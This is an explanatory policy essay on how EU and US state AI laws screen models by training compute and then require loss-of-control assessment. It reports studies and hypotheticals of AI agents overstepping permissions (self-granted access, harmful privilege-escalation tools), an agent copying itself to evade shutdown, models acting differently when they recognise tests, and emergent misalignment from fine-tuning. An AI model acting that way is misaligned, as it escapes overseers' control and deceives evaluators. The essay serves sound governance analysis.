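# AI rules that screen models by training compute and then require loss-of-control assessment

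## Why the rules separate selecting a model from assessing it

Laws on advanced AI in the European Union and several American states work in two stages. The first, the compute screen, selects models by the amount of computation used to train them. The second, the assessment stage, requires the developer of a selected model to look for severe risks, test for them, judge them and report the result. One of those risks is loss of control, which means people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

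The first law-like version of these rules was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set a training-compute threshold for reporting duties. President Trump revoked it on returning to office (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 2025). The four laws that now matter most are the EU AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes a threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most compute-heavy models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage severe risks, and to report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act,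 which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The Illinois law adds yearly independent audits from 2028. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the California law inspired the other two state laws. Congress also has several bipartisan bills before it, but none had become law when Tam surveyed the field in November (*United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, 2026).

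### Compute, capability, propensity, control

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps computers perform to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues compare it to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which makes the case for the two-stage design, gives a worked example. One Nvidia A100, a chip for AI data centres, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. To reach 10^25 FLOP, where the EU's presumption begins, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, and more in practice because chips rarely run at their peak rate. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of that size would cost roughly $7 million, assuming an optimistic rental price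 and excluding staff.

Capability is what a model can do when someone makes it try, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. For example, an AI agent might need information from a server log it has no permission to open. A capability assessment would test whether the agent could grant itself the permission, while a propensity assessment would test whether it would do so when it could also stop and ask.

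*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on nearly 6,000 tasks built around choices of this kind. The model gets two tools that finish the same job, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning about the damage the harmful one would do. The safe tool then returns errors while the researchers add pressure, such as deadlines or dwindling resources. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% on the resulting measure of harmful choices when the harmful tools had revealing names, such as "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access". The score rose to 59.3% when the researchers gave the same tools bland names, such as "enable_direct_log_access_mode", even though the tools worked as before and the warnings remained. The tests used simulated tools and 2025 models and deliberately blocked the safe option, so the percentages don't predict how often an agent would misbehave in real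 use. They do show that a model's propensity can change a lot while its capability stays the same.

Researchers disagree about how severe an incident must be to count as loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour. For example, an agent that administers a company's servers might copy itself onto rented machines elsewhere, and the copies might keep running after engineers switch off the original. If the engineers found and deleted the copies the same afternoon, the incident might meet the looser definition but would clearly not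 meet the stricter one.

### A cheap test before an expensive one

A regulator worried about such a model would ideally test every model for danger, but good tests are slow, disputed and late. Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's results, and failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Pistillo and colleagues add that no standard method exists, so two evaluators may pick different tests for the same ability and disagree about the answer. Some tests also need rare experts or involve information that governments keep secret. Nobody can evaluate a model before it exists, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that people often learn what a system can do only after training or even deploying it.

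Other regulators have faced the same problem and also screen cases before assessing them in depth. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins an ecological assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration and does a thorough study only if it does. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks, though the user count doesn't show what those risks are.

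Heim and Koessler propose screening AI models by training compute. They reason that models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss, a measure of prediction errors. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk, because people can misuse them for worse ends, will rely on them more heavily, and have more to fear if the models pursue aims that nobody intended. These correlations are all loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

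The rules screen models by training compute mostly because it is convenient. Developers can calculate the figure easily, and can estimate it before training starts because they have to budget for the chips anyway. Cutting compute to stay under the threshold usually produces a weaker model, which gives developers a reason not to do it. Compute also tracks spending, so a high threshold leaves universities and small start-ups alone. A cloud company could confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data, but this advantage remains mostly potential. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no regime with an independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers report.

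Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a crude measure should trigger duties that are relatively light and leave the final decision open, such as notifying the regulator, running evaluations and assessing risks. Burdensome and definitive requirements should wait for a better measure. Compute thus serves only as an "initial filter", and safeguards depend on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add protections before going further. For instance, a developer might decide that any model able to copy itself onto outside servers needs tighter containment before release. The filter can also trigger a few immediate precautions, such as guarding the model's files against theft, as long as the developer may drop them if the tests find little to worry about.

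Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add risk itself to the same scheme as a third measure. They argue that a limit on risk, defined as a given amount of harm at a given probability, would in theory be the best basis for deciding on safeguards. But they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for that, so for now such limits should mainly help developers choose their capability thresholds. They also argue that crossing or not crossing a compute threshold should never determine whether a risky activity goes ahead.

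Heim and Koessler had pre-training in mind, the long first run in which a model learns from a mass of data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that later reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model have since become relatively more important, which weakens the link between pre-training compute and capability. I think the argument for screening by compute before assessing models still holds, as long as compute sorts models better than chance and no equally easy measure sorts them better.

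### What a compute count leaves out

The filter argument fits misuse well. If a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen, the model's capabilities are mainly what matter, because the malice comes from the user. Loss of control need not involve a malicious user. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in frontier models, says that loss of control requires both strong capabilities and propensities to use them to take control. The capabilities it lists, following earlier research, include deception and autonomous replication. The propensities include power-seeking and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend.

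A count of FLOP does not measure the second list. Two developers could use the same compute but fine-tune differently, so that one model stops at a permission barrier and the other works around it. Sehwag and colleagues found that a model's general capability was largely decoupled from its safety propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports a compatible result in a much milder setting, where differences in traits such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in task performance among systems with similar capability profiles. Risk aversion is very different from a tendency to seize servers, so this result supports the distinction between capability and propensity more than it supports any particular fear about loss of control.

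Compute can still be a useful screen for loss of control. A model needs both sufficient capability and bad propensities to pose this risk, so a rule that picked out every sufficiently capable model would also pick out every model with both. Neither a compute threshold nor a capability threshold alone can distinguish those models from capable ones without bad propensities, so the assessment stage has to do that.

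A developer can avoid asking whether a model would try to escape control, at least for a while, by assuming that any model able to do so would try. This is a reasonable policy while few models have the abilities. It becomes hard to sustain once most frontier models have them, and a claim that a model is safe will then probably depend on evidence about its behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), citing the International AI Safety Report, puts current capabilities below what loss of control would require, but notes that systems already use their limited abilities of this sort in certain scenarios. That judgement may soon be out of date. By November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues could list models that had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases, though these are component abilities and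 fall well short of a permanent loss of human control.

Evidence about propensity is also harder to get. An evaluator can measure capability by pushing the model to do its best, but measuring propensity requires observing the model in a situation it does not recognise as a test. According to the International AI Safety Report, models increasingly identify certain tasks as evaluations and behave differently in them. Even where results exist, it is often unclear what they imply about loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes the evidence as scattered and unevenly evaluated, with many evaluations reporting scores that nobody has linked to the risk.

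### How the errors of the two stages combine

The rules can miss a dangerous model at either stage, so the share they catch is the share selected for assessment multiplied by the share of those that the assessment identifies. In an invented example, the compute screen selects 90 of 100 dangerous models, and the assessment identifies 60% of those 90, or 54. Of the 46 missed, 10 were never assessed and 36 passed the assessment.

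Suppose a legislature can improve only one stage. If it perfects the screen, all 100 models reach the assessment, which still recognises 60% of them, so the total rises from 54 to 60. If it instead raises the assessment's recognition rate to 90%, the total rises to 81.

| Invented case | Screen selects | Assessment recognises | Caught by both | Never assessed | Assessed and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
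| Starting point | 90% | 60% | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| Perfect screen | 100% | 60% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Better assessment | 90% | 90% | 81% | 10% | 9% |

If the screen selects a share s of dangerous models and the assessment recognises a share a of those, the two together catch s × a. Here s is 0.9 and a is 0.6, so adding one percentage point to the screen's share raises the total by 0.6 points, while adding one to the assessment's share raises it by 0.9. The same improvement therefore raises the total more at the weaker stage. In other cases the weaker stage could be the screen. If it selected only 40% of dangerous models, the two stages together would catch no more than 40% of dangerous models, even with a flawless assessment.

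This calculation assumes that the assessment works equally well on whatever models the screen selects, which could easily be false. The usual way to catch more dangerous models with a compute screen is to lower the threshold, but this also brings in many harmless ones. The Institute for Law & AI calls the two possible errors overinclusion and underinclusion, and warns that a threshold may produce both at once. If the extra models overload the evaluators and their recognition rate drops from 60% to 54%, the rules will catch 54 out of 100 dangerous models even with a perfect screen, the same number as before.

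## How the compute screen selects models

The European Union uses two training-compute thresholds to sort models, while the American states use one. EU law also lets the developer and the European Commission dispute the result. The states have no such procedure, but they use a revenue test to decide how much a selected developer must do.

### The European screen

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Developers can't easily measure these properties, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a compute threshold. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. Developers typically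 use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on a large amount of data. The Commission estimated that training eight models of roughly that size took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP each.

Training compute above 10^23 FLOP is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, but an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP does. The guidelines don't bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

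Providers of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP have documentation and copyright duties, but only those with models in the top tier must assess systemic risk. Article 51 of the Act places a model in that tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission doesn't have to show what the model can do, and a provider that considers its model unremarkable has to produce the evidence. The Commission can adjust the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law.

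A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Providers budget for their chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, because its own later training adds to the count. The provider reports the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains the estimate. This duty has applied since August 2025, and according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission could enforce it with fines starting a year later.

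When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture and training data. The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so a model with the same abilities might belong in the top tier one year but not a few years later.

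A provider can leave the tier by showing that its model is weak, but not by arguing that filters and monitoring make a powerful model safe. The Commission's position is that these safeguards mitigate a risk that still exists.

A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its rebuttal. If the Commission rejects the rebuttal, those duties date from when the model met the threshold. If it accepts the rebuttal, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

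A model below 10^25 FLOP can still enter the top tier if the European Commission designates it. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this route exists for models that may pose systemic risks without reaching the compute threshold. The Commission may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include benchmark results and numbers of users. The duties begin when the provider learns of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only for reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission can also designate a model that crossed 10^25 FLOP if the provider failed to notify it. The duties then apply from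 the date the model crossed the threshold, and the Commission may fine the provider.

### California's screen and its revenue test

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU figure. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute. Unlike the EU rules, SB 53 has no two-week notice, no rebuttal procedure, and no way for the state to designate a model below the threshold.

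A revenue test then identifies the large frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Including affiliates prevents a rich company from avoiding the test by training its models through a small subsidiary. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework and report how they assessed catastrophic risks, which include a model evading the control of its developer or user. The revenue threshold was originally $100 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, raising it was one of several changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

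A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but whose revenue is below $500 million has much lighter duties, none of which requires it to find out whether people could lose control of the model. With each new model, it must publish a short report giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

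Such a developer could easily exist, because a new company can train a model with investors' money before it has sold anything. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price, the chips for 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. If a start-up with no revenue trained such a model in 2026 and first earned more than $500 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer only in 2028.

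California's process for changing its thresholds is also slower than the EU's. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that coverage. Only the Legislature can make the change. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definitions by regulation, but the Assembly committee's analysis lists that power among the provisions removed.

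### New York and Illinois

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act combined the threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. The final version, which Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, replaces the cost test with California's revenue test. A company that spent $150 million of its investors' money on one training run would have met the old cost test immediately, but under the final text it has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

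Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the bill's thresholds "materially identical" to those of the other two states. The table compares the replacement text of the RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), with SB 315, officially titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from the Illinois General Assembly.

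| | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
| Compute test | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Same |
| What counts toward it | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, affiliates included | Same |
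| Link to the state | Model developed or operated in New York | Model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in Illinois |
| Main duties of frontier developers with less revenue | Short transparency report, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, incident reports within 72 hours | Same, plus whistleblower protection |
| Official review of the law | Yearly from 2028, by an office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly from 2029, by the state's emergency management agency |

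New York also exempts academic research, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes. Illinois's lighter duties are weaker than they appear because the civil penalties for failing to publish a required document or report an incident apply only to large frontier developers.

### Estimating training compute

The Commission lets providers estimate training compute from either the hardware or the model. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed the chips achieved. For example, 200,000 chip-hours on A100s running at half their peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second come to about 10^23 FLOP.

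The other method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in training, a model first uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter per token. The Commission cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues for the formula and recommends it only for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so entering their full parameter count would overestimate the compute.

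Take a dense model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is well above 10^23, so the model is probably general-purpose under EU law, but the compute is below the thresholds of 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in California. The developer could extend the run to almost 24 trillion tokens before crossing the EU's 10^25 threshold.

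Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimated training compute of Llama 3.1 405B is almost four times the EU threshold but less than two-fifths of California's. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while on this estimate it isn't a frontier model in any of the three states. Meta put the model on the market before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to bring it into line with the EU rules.

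The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. This margin of error doesn't change the result for either example. Even if the true figure for the smaller model were 30% higher, it would be 8.2 × 10^24, still below 10^25. But a provider that estimated 8 × 10^24 could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold without knowing it.

### What counts toward the total

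The formula covers a single training run on existing data. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model). For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only compute that directly updates the parameters.

Synthetic data can change the result considerably. If the data isn't public, the provider must count the compute used to generate all of it, including data it discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

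Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model used a larger, 400-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens, and kept one trillion of them for the smaller model's 15-trillion-token training set. Generating text needs only the two forward operations per parameter per token, so generating all 10 trillion tokens would take 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for training gives 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the smaller model over the EU threshold. The compute used to train the larger model would not count, because the Commission excludes the training of "parent" models in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another. The Commission also excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public data.

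The Commission's counting rules don't name reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, something scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The adjustments clearly count because they update the parameters. The attempts can use a lot of compute too, and they should count under the general rule because the model couldn't learn without them. The Commission's treatment of discarded synthetic data supports this reading, but the Commission hasn't stated it explicitly. It excludes the compute used to train reward models, the separate models that often do the scoring. The state laws expressly include reinforcement learning, but don't mention synthetic data or specify whether unsuccessful attempts count.

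Whether a discarded run counts in the EU depends on what the developer keeps from it. Compute used for exploratory research doesn't count if it helps the final model only through what the researchers learned, and neither does compute used in failed attempts to generate data. But if the developer starts a new run from parameters trained in an old one, the compute used to train those parameters counts. Compute used to test the finished model doesn't count if the tests are only diagnostic. The state laws refer to "the original training run" and give no rule for abandoned runs.

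### When someone else modifies the model

If a provider keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. Another company that trains the model further becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the original training compute. It chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of additional data takes more compute.

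For Llama 3.1 405B, one third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the whole model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A company that trained Llama on one billion tokens of its own documents would use about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/15,600 of the original compute. Even a laboratory that modified Llama using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would stay below the limit, although that much compute would put a new model in the EU's top tier. Above the limit, the laboratory would have to notify the Commission and take on the full duties of a systemic-risk provider for the modified model.

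If a modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama's parameter and token counts are public, so its modifiers can calculate the higher limit. Someone modifying an equally large model with undisclosed figures could become a provider after about a quarter as much training.

A model can also cross the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP even if no single company used that much compute on it. If a second company used another 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train the 70-billion-parameter model further, it would become a provider because it used more than one third of the original compute. The original 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP would also count toward its model's total, bringing it to 1.03 × 10^25, so the presumption of systemic risk should apply.

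The state laws have no one-third rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. The laws are less clear about heavy retraining. Suppose a laboratory used 7 × 10^25 operations to retrain Llama 3.1 405B. Because the original run counts, the total would be about 1.08 × 10^26, enough to make the result a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and the laboratory's own 7 × 10^25 falls short. On a literal reading, this would be a frontier model without a frontier developer, although a court might instead count Meta's original run toward the laboratory's compute.

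## Which models the compute screen misses or selects needlessly

A compute threshold can misclassify a model even when the developer counts training compute exactly. A developer may build a dangerous model with compute below the threshold, or use more than 10^25 FLOP to train one that poses little risk. For loss of control, missing a dangerous model is the worse error because its developer has no duty to look for the danger, while selecting a model needlessly mostly wastes money and evaluators' time.

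### Capable models below the threshold

Developers keep getting the same performance from less training compute by improving their data, model designs and training methods. Pistillo and colleagues cite research that valued these improvements at a doubling of the training budget every nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP when the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 would take a tenth as much in December 2026, 30 months later:

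10^25 ÷ 2^(30/9) ≈ 10^24 FLOP

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long a fixed threshold keeps selecting models with a given ability. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. A developer could match it with less than 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, after about 20 months, and with less than 10^25 FLOP after about four years. The true intervals could be much shorter or longer. Measuring efficiency gains on the largest models is prohibitively expensive and breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, according to *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre.

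Some models just under the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP perform like models above it. When developers don't disclose their training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores, and it tested this method on models whose compute it knew. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which had used 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 70B, which had used 6.3 × 10^24. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so neither result is strong evidence by itself. Still, a regulator relying only on the scores would probably have selected both models.

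Distillation widens the gap because the Commission doesn't count the large model's own training toward the small model's total. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate one trillion tokens for a 30-billion-parameter model, which trains on 10 trillion tokens altogether. Generating the data takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP and training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24, so the total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU threshold. Including the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train Llama would raise the total to four times the threshold.

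Counting the large model's training in full would cause the opposite error. If a hundred developers trained small models on Llama's outputs, all of those models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, however little they had learned. Often nobody could calculate the total. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a training dataset whose makers used 17 models, many with undisclosed compute. They would treat generating such general-purpose data as separate from training, which would lower the total in the example to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

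Developers and users can also improve performance by spending more compute each time a model runs. They can have the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. In 50 independent attempts, the model will find at least one solution 92% of the time:

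1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

The compute for those 50 attempts doesn't count toward any of the thresholds if a customer runs them after release. Because such compute also breaks the link between benchmark scores and training compute, Epoch AI doesn't use its benchmark method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Based on their size, Epoch thinks the smaller versions, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. In PropensityBench, o4-mini chose harmful tools much more often once the tools had bland names. If Epoch is right, and the EU's broader way of counting compute doesn't change the result, the AI Act doesn't presume that o4-mini poses systemic risk.

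Repeated attempts would help with only some steps toward loss of control. An AI agent can search a copy of a program for security flaws thousands of times without consequences, but a single failed attempt to leave a monitored server may alert engineers.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article defending compute thresholds, suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for inference (running a trained model). The state laws already include reinforcement learning. Inference is harder to include because the amount depends on the customer. One may run a model for a second and another for a day. Erben and colleagues would count inference compute only when the developer uses it during training, because customers otherwise decide how to use it.

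Despite these gaps, a compute screen will probably select the first model with a new dangerous ability. Transformer argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. The screen is much less reliable for models that reach the same ability later with less compute. The EU can designate such a model individually, but somebody has to notice it first, and the states have no designation procedure.

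### Changes in propensity that cost almost no compute

Developers can change a model's propensities with far less compute than it takes to make the model more capable. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on narrow data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect with different data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then tried to repair the model by adjusting its internal activity toward honesty while it ran. Depending on the method, this cut the rate of misaligned answers to 24.2% or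 20.8% and raised the honesty score above that of the original model. This second change in the model's propensities used no further training compute.

These results measure answers to questions, and an agent that gives bad answers may be no more likely to seize a server. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment also varied from one test question to another, and that they could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. They tried different training schedules but found no strong case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned, so a developer probably can't rely on changing the schedule to prevent the problem.

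The compute involved is tiny next to the EU's limit for modifications, one third of the original training compute. Suppose the fine-tuning data came to 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 to 100 novels. For a dense 70-billion-parameter model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, the figures would be:

Fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

EU limit: 6.3 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

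The company could repeat the fine-tuning 500,000 times before reaching the limit. Each run would take about seven and a half chip-hours on A100s running at half their peak speed.

A weak model won't escape human control however bad its propensities are, so emergent misalignment in a weak model isn't a failure of the compute screen.

The reply doesn't work for a capable model that someone modifies after its assessment. Suppose a provider assesses a systemic-risk model and publishes its parameters, and another company fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of bad data. That company is far below the one-third limit, so it doesn't become a provider or have to assess the result. The original assessment may still be useful if it found that the model lacked the abilities needed to escape control, because so little training probably adds few new ones. But if it found that the model was able to escape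 but unlikely to try, the fine-tuning could make that finding worthless. The reply will also become weaker for unselected models as efficiency gains let developers train more capable models with less than 10^25 FLOP.

### Models selected needlessly

The EU meant its top tier to be small. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said the 10^25 FLOP threshold was intended to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code of Practice had 5 to 15 providers in mind, and warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold.

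Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes exceeded the threshold, and another 22 that it thinks were probably below it but can't rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the number must be higher by now. Epoch counts each large training run once and ignores fine-tuned variants. The total is uncertain because Epoch rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models and gives no figure for eight.

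Some models on the list are doubtful candidates for a loss-of-control assessment. Three of the 33, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video. GPT-4, trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, was among the most advanced models in 2023 but is far from it today. The provider of such a model would have to rebut the presumption to avoid the assessment.

Forecasts show the number of models above the threshold growing quickly, but at different rates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) puts 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, with a 5% chance of more than 306. Its growth rates imply about 77 at the end of 2026. Erben and colleagues projected the count for three dates up to August 2026, with uncertainty ranges that together ran from 25 to 2,007 models. The chairs' warning about hundreds of models is therefore plausible, but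 the central forecast doesn't reach that level until around 2028 or later.

The number of models above California's higher threshold will also grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. But the states' revenue test limits the burden that needless selection places on smaller companies.

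### Whether the EU has updated its threshold

Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, taking into account developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

The dispute over whether to raise the threshold became public in 2025. France and Germany pressed for a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The French company Mistral had an obvious interest in this, since Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and of Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25, and both would fall below a threshold of 10^26. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025. Later that year,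 the study by Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. External experts wrote the study, and it did not represent the Commission's position.

In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). No change has become public since, so the threshold appears to remain at 10^25 FLOP as of December 2026.

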